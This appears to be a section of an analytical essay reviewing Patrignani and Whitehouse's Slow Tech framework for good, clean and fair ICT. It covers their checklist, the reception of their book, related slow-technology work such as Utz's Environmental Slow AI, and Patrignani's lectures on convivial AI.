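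In their article on the subject, Patrignani and Whitehouse propose Slow Tech as a way to connect the two. The company would first identify the social, ethical and environmental effects of its own products, and then check whether its CSR strategy deals with them. It would use good, clean and fair as criteria in both steps. The phone maker would have to count the sealed battery and the addictive software as part of its social responsibility, and the schools would not make up for them.

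This is a sensible use of the three tests because it directs attention to a company's main business rather than its charitable projects. There is less evidence that companies will adopt it. According to its abstract, the article's three company cases illustrate the challenges of implementing Slow Tech, and progress in corporate settings needs further study.

The commercial argument is that customers will reward responsible firms. The overview of clean ICT cites a Nielsen survey in which the share of people willing to pay extra for products from socially and environmentally committed companies rose from 45% in 2011 to 55% in 2014. But people say they will pay extra more readily than they do it, and Nielsen itself asked in its subtitle whether the concern turns into consumption. Laws on repair and supply chains would affect every competitor, so they seem more promising than waiting for customers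 to choose responsible firms.

### The roadmap and the checklist

The 2015 roadmap article assigns tasks to everyone with a stake in ICT. Professional associations would write the three tests into their codes of ethics. Vendors would design recyclable hardware and check their supply chains. Cloud providers would use standard data formats, so customers could leave, and would disclose where their electricity comes from. Countries that receive e-waste would press for international rules to control it. The article also counts the planet and future generations as stakeholders, though others would have to represent them.

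It is a rather loose roadmap, since it has no dates and nobody is in charge of it. Patrignani and Whitehouse say themselves that somebody still has to turn the actions into a sequence with a timetable. They also propose a checklist for assessing a whole supply chain, and give examples of what it might cover under clean and fair:

- the sources of the raw materials in the chips
- the processes for making microprocessors
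- working conditions in hardware suppliers' plants
- the contractual arrangements of software developers
- the methods for developing applications
- the power consumption of data centres
- where the waste ends up.

Their 2013 paper warned against formal checklists. This checklist is harder to reconcile with that warning than the list of jobs is, because they hope it will develop into standards and certification that consumers can look for when buying. But the 2013 paper left room for a future "standard or a brand", so they may have objected only to ticking boxes without thinking.

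They were probably right to move towards a checklist, which is much harder to satisfy than a compass, their favourite metaphor. Any company can say that it is heading in the right direction. The 2013 paper on APOTECAchemo answers only one of these seven questions about the robot, the one about development methods. Anyone who had gone through the list would have noticed the gaps before calling the robot clean and fair.

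However, the checklist is only a set of topics. It has no thresholds, so a company whose data centres use an enormous amount of electricity could answer the question just by reporting the figure. The article says that the work of building proper tests "has not yet taken place". It also gives no sample items for good ICT, although some would be easy to write. For example, an assessor could check whether a blind person can use a product, or whether users can delete their data.

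### When the criteria conflict

Patrignani and Whitehouse do not rank the three criteria. In the roadmap article they add that good, clean and fair should not be seen as the highest values in a larger hierarchy either, because they took these criteria from food. Without a ranking, designers have little help when one demand conflicts with another.

Such conflicts are common. Better wages and cleaner production raise prices, so poorer people may be unable to afford a device that would do them good. Slow Food's idea of fairness includes affordable prices, so the conflict can arise even within that one criterion. Keeping a phone for ten years is clean, but the phone becomes unsafe if its maker stops issuing security updates. Open software would let a hospital repair its own robot, but the people responsible for patient safety might prefer that nobody alter it. A ban on exporting old electronics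 would keep toxic waste out of Accra, but crude enforcement would also block working second-hand computers that people would use for years.

Better design can remove some of these conflicts. A phone maker can promise updates for ten years, and customs officers can test whether an exported computer works. For the other conflicts, the closest the articles come to a method is bringing all the stakeholders together, which helps only if the right people are there. Loccioni consulted nurses and clinicians, who could explain what would make the robot good, but the people who mined its metals or will dismantle it had no chance to object.

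One way to handle this is to treat a few demands as minimum conditions, such as no forced labour and no unsafe medical devices, and to allow trade-offs only once those are met. A hospital could then pay more for a robot with better suppliers, or accept a less repairable one because it is safer, but it could not buy one made with forced labour, even if the robot protected nurses. Patrignani and Whitehouse don't propose such a rule, but their certification scheme would need something like it, because a certifier will eventually have to reject some applicants.

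## How was the book received and used?

People who knew the authors or their field welcomed the book, but it seems to have had little influence beyond that group. Brief searches in English and Italian found no independent review and only one work by an outsider that cites it, though they may well have missed others. Most of the visible use since 2018 has been by Patrignani himself, in teaching and in lectures on AI.

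### The endorsements

The publisher's page for *Slow Tech and ICT* lists ten promotional endorsements under the heading "Reviews".

Deborah Johnson, whose work the book's argument relies on, calls the idea "simple but powerful" and likes its optimism. Bernd Carsten Stahl, then at De Montfort University, praises the book's emphasis on taking time to reflect. Viola Schiaffonati, who teaches computer ethics at the Politecnico di Milano, describes the book as a roadmap and its slow perspective as a compass. Charles Ess, a professor of media studies in Oslo, is the most enthusiastic and calls the book "a watershed contribution" to collaboration between ethics and ICT design.

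The endorsers mostly praise the book's vision. None mentions the people who mine the metals or assemble the devices, although the book's "fair" test is about these people. Johnson also calls the idea "Slow Technology", which is Hallnäs and Redström's name for a different idea.

Several endorsers had worked with the authors. Rebecca Lee Hammons of Ball State University wrote a paper with both of them on teaching corporate social responsibility, which the book's references list as a submitted manuscript. Iordanis Kavathatzopoulos of Uppsala University co-wrote the 2012 paper about the limits of ICT with Patrignani. Gino Romiti is innovation director at Loccioni, the company Patrignani advises. Although the book is aimed at businesses, only two endorsers are from industry, Romiti and Anne Goldberg of the chemical company Solvay.

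Such ties are normal, because authors often suggest whom to ask, but they make the praise weak evidence of how outsiders saw the book. Kavathatzopoulos is the most restrained of the ten, writing that people need practical tools and that Slow Tech offers "some of these".

### A commentary from before the book

The closest thing to an independent review is a four-page commentary on an article, *The clean side of Slow Tech*, published almost three years before the book. Kathrin Otrel-Cass of Aalborg University in Denmark wrote the commentary, and the *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society* printed it with the article in 2015. The journal received and accepted the commentary on the same day, so it was probably invited.

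In *Towards more responsibility in ICT*, Otrel-Cass (2015) mostly agrees with Patrignani and Whitehouse and calls their comparison with Slow Food timely. She adds that sustainable ICT also has a social and human side. This point is easy to answer, because the article she was discussing covered only the clean test, which is one of their three tests.

Her point about behaviour is harder to answer. Following the environmental researcher Paul Stern, she argues that researchers should establish which actions make a real difference, and then look at the values, beliefs and norms that lead people to act. Slow Tech needs something like this because it depends on people keeping their devices for longer. Someone who buys a new phone every two years because their friends do will not keep one for six just because the battery is easy to change. In their 2019 article, Patrignani and Whitehouse still only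 ask users to choose their purchases better, without explaining what would lead them to do so.

### The one outside citation

The outside work that cites the book is *User Experience Considered Harmful (for the Planet)* (Löchtefeld, 2023), a short, deliberately provocative paper for a workshop on climate change and human-computer interaction. Löchtefeld argues that the industry's obsession with smooth user experience makes devices less sustainable. He mentions Slow Tech in passing as one of several proposed ways out of the cycle of making, using and discarding devices, citing the book and the 2014 article. He doesn't discuss the three tests, and he cites another writer, Sabine Lebel, for the idea of slowing production, consumption and disposal.

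This is a pity, because his two examples are good test cases for Slow Tech. One is endless scrolling, where an app loads posts before the user reaches them. If each of Instagram's 1.386 billion daily users loads one 173-kilobyte image they never see, they waste about 0.24 petabytes of data. Löchtefeld does not convert this into energy because published estimates vary too much. He suggests making people press a button for more posts, as many apps did before fast mobile internet. The button would probably help apps meet both Slow Tech's "clean" test and its demand that good ICT help people spend time offline.

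Löchtefeld's other example is repair, where the good and clean tests may conflict. Twenty years ago people had to install operating systems and struggle with drivers, and they learned something about their machines by doing so. Today's phones require no such knowledge. Löchtefeld hypothesizes that people who understand how a device fits together make better decisions about repairing it, so interfaces may need a little more friction. But Patrignani and Whitehouse want good ICT to be simple and to take little effort, which matters most to people with disabilities. To avoid making computers hard to use again, Löchtefeld suggests well-timed hints during normal use. These might satisfy both tests, but he had not yet tried them.

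### Other writing on slow technology

Later writers on slow technology seem to have drawn mainly on other sources. The clearest example is Utz's *Environmental Slow AI* (2026), a position paper for a workshop at a large machine learning conference. Utz traces Slow AI to Hallnäs and Redström's 2001 article, then to work on slow design and a 2020 essay by Jeremy Crampton. Utz does not cite Patrignani and Whitehouse, although they had also combined slowness with environmental concerns.

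Utz proposes five principles for systems that generate text or images:

- Restraint: the system treats not using AI as a real option.
- Sufficiency: the output is only as large as the task needs, so a simple question gets a sentence and not an essay.
- Selectivity: the system deletes outputs unless the user chooses to keep them.
- Material visibility: users see the energy or water cost when they make a request.
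- Friction: the system pauses before expensive operations.

Restraint raises a question close to Weizenbaum's about whether to delegate a task to a machine, except that the user faces it at every request. Utz also proposes a way to measure restraint. Evaluators would collect prompts that a conventional tool handles equally well, such as sums for a calculator. The system's "restraint rate" would be the percentage of these prompts for which it declines or recommends the other tool. This measure is more specific than anything in the 2015 checklist, but a system that refused everything would score 100%, so evaluators would also need to count refusals where AI clearly helps.

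Utz could have drawn on Slow Tech's attention to the whole supply chain. The paper reports that hardware manufacturing causes most of the toxicity and resource depletion from generative AI, but its five principles all concern the system people use rather than how the hardware is made.

Utz also discusses the criticism that Slow Food shifts responsibility from producers to individual consumers. This criticism applies at least as strongly to Patrignani and Whitehouse. Utz replies that designers should take that responsibility. Patrignani and Whitehouse can give the same reply and add that they want laws against unrepairable products, but their hope that customers will reward responsible firms is open to the criticism.

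*Slow Computing* (2020), by Alistair Fraser and Rob Kitchin of Maynooth University in Ireland, is more about the user's own life. In an article introducing the book, Fraser and Kitchin (2020) describe feeling constantly online and unable to escape the collection of their data. They recommend disconnecting from work in the evenings, using privacy tools and open-source software, and campaigning together for digital rights. Their advice overlaps with good ICT, especially on privacy and time offline, but has much less to do with mines and factories. They credit the slow living movement and don't mention Patrignani and Whitehouse. This is only weak evidence that the book doesn't mention them either, since a short promotional article is unlikely to list every predecessor.

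The *Slow Technology Reader* (2025), edited by Carolyn Strauss, is a much larger project, with 35 chapters by more than 60 authors. Its topics include hand looms, a chai stall and Indigenous knowledge in AI development. Guy (2026), reviewing the collection, writes that a slow approach draws attention to the planetary resources and human labour behind digital systems. This is close to the clean and fair tests. Guy does not mention Patrignani and Whitehouse either, though one of the chapters might.

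Designers have also applied slow technology to chatbots. In *Mimetic Poet* (2024), people assemble a poem from a fixed set of physical words and wait for a language model to respond. *8bit-GPT* (2025) puts a chatbot behind an old Macintosh interface, where the delays make people more aware of the tool. Both projects are meant to encourage reflection during use, which was also Hallnäs and Redström's aim.

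Hallnäs and Redström published 12 years before the Kolding paper, which probably explains part of their greater influence. Their idea is also easier to use in research. A designer can build a slow chatbot in a few months and watch people use it, whereas testing a claim about a supply chain requires access to mines and factories.

The name causes further confusion because other projects use similar ones. Pietro Jarre, an engineer who has worked with the Polytechnic of Turin, promotes a "clean, good and fair" digital environment through an association called Sloweb, according to Renewable Matter's *Pietro Jarre*. In France, Frédéric Bordage advocates "Slow.tech", which Green IO (2025) presents as more radical than making high technology greener. Neither source connects these projects to the book. Jarre's wording may come directly from Slow Food, which began in the same region of Italy.

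### Teaching

Hammons wrote in her endorsement that she looked forward to using the book in class. Schiaffonati's faculty website hosts the Kolding paper by Patrignani and Whitehouse in a folder named "CE", presumably for computer ethics. These are signs of interest, but they don't show that either taught from the book.

The evidence is better for Patrignani's own course at the Politecnico di Torino, which he describes in *Teaching Computer Ethics*, his 2020 thesis at Uppsala. He concentrates on engineers because they make many of the basic design choices. His students analyse the network of people with a stake in a technology and ask whether the technology is good, clean and fair.

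The two tools work well together. For example, a class studying a food delivery app could start by listing everyone the app affects, including the couriers and the people who dismantle their old phones. That list would make it much harder to call the app fair after talking only to its customers.

The thesis's abstract reports "interesting results" from the course but gives no figures. It would be useful but difficult to find out whether former students design anything differently.

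By December 2019 Patrignani and Whitehouse had reduced Slow Tech to "three simple questions" and wanted ethics to become a capacity for everyday reflection instead of an abstract set of rules. This seems to be a return to treating Slow Tech as a compass, after the checklist and certification plans of 2015. Open questions suit a classroom better than a certification scheme does, because students can usefully debate whether a phone is fair.

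### Patrignani on AI

Patrignani has applied Slow Tech to AI in at least two lectures. In one, *La tecnologia non e' un destino* ("Technology is not destiny"), given in Milan in November 2019, he used Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing (Patrignani, 2019). A decision is a computation that a programmer can automate, while a choice requires judgement. Patrignani wants AI to support people in making choices without replacing them.

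He worried about a gradual shift from forecasting to prescribing. Software finds a correlation, a company treats it as a prediction, and eventually the prediction determines what people do. He argued that correlations only suggest hypotheses, which people then have to test. He concluded that computer scientists must take responsibility for saying what can and cannot be automated.

This is a sensible warning, but the lecture gives no method for telling choices from decisions. The line between them can also move. A bank manager who weighs a loan application is making a choice. Once the bank has turned the manager's criteria into a score, judging the same application looks like a decision, although the consequences for the applicant are just as serious.

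Patrignani was harsher in Genoa in December 2025, when he called centralised AI controlled by the largest technology companies socially, ethically and environmentally unsustainable (*IA e tecnologie conviviali*, Patrignani 2025). In other words, it fails all the criteria he and Whitehouse had taken from von Schomberg. He also cited a finding that 95% of companies' generative AI projects produced no value, but the finding concerned business returns in 2025 and is poor evidence of what AI can do.

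His figures on energy were much more accurate than in 2017. He put data centres' electricity use at 536 TWh in 2025, about 11% above the International Energy Agency's estimate.

The lecture also covered people who label training data, whom the pair's articles had largely left out. About 49,000 people in 150 countries labelled the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, which researchers used to train image-recognition systems. The fair test applies to these workers as much as to miners and factory staff, since a modern AI system depends on both groups.

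As an alternative, Patrignani proposed "convivial" AI, digital tools that are open, community-based, decentralised, interoperable and under human control. One of his examples is Kaituhi, a transcription project for Māori in which the data stay with the community. Others are small, low-power systems that detect faults in motors, and language models that run on a laptop.

These four properties mostly concern who controls the technology, so convivial AI could still fail the clean and fair tests. For example, thousands of laptops may use more energy than one efficient data centre doing the same work. Patrignani's slides include the Fairphone and the repairable Framework laptop as Slow Tech case studies. Running a small open model on one of these devices would come closer to meeting the good, clean and fair tests together.
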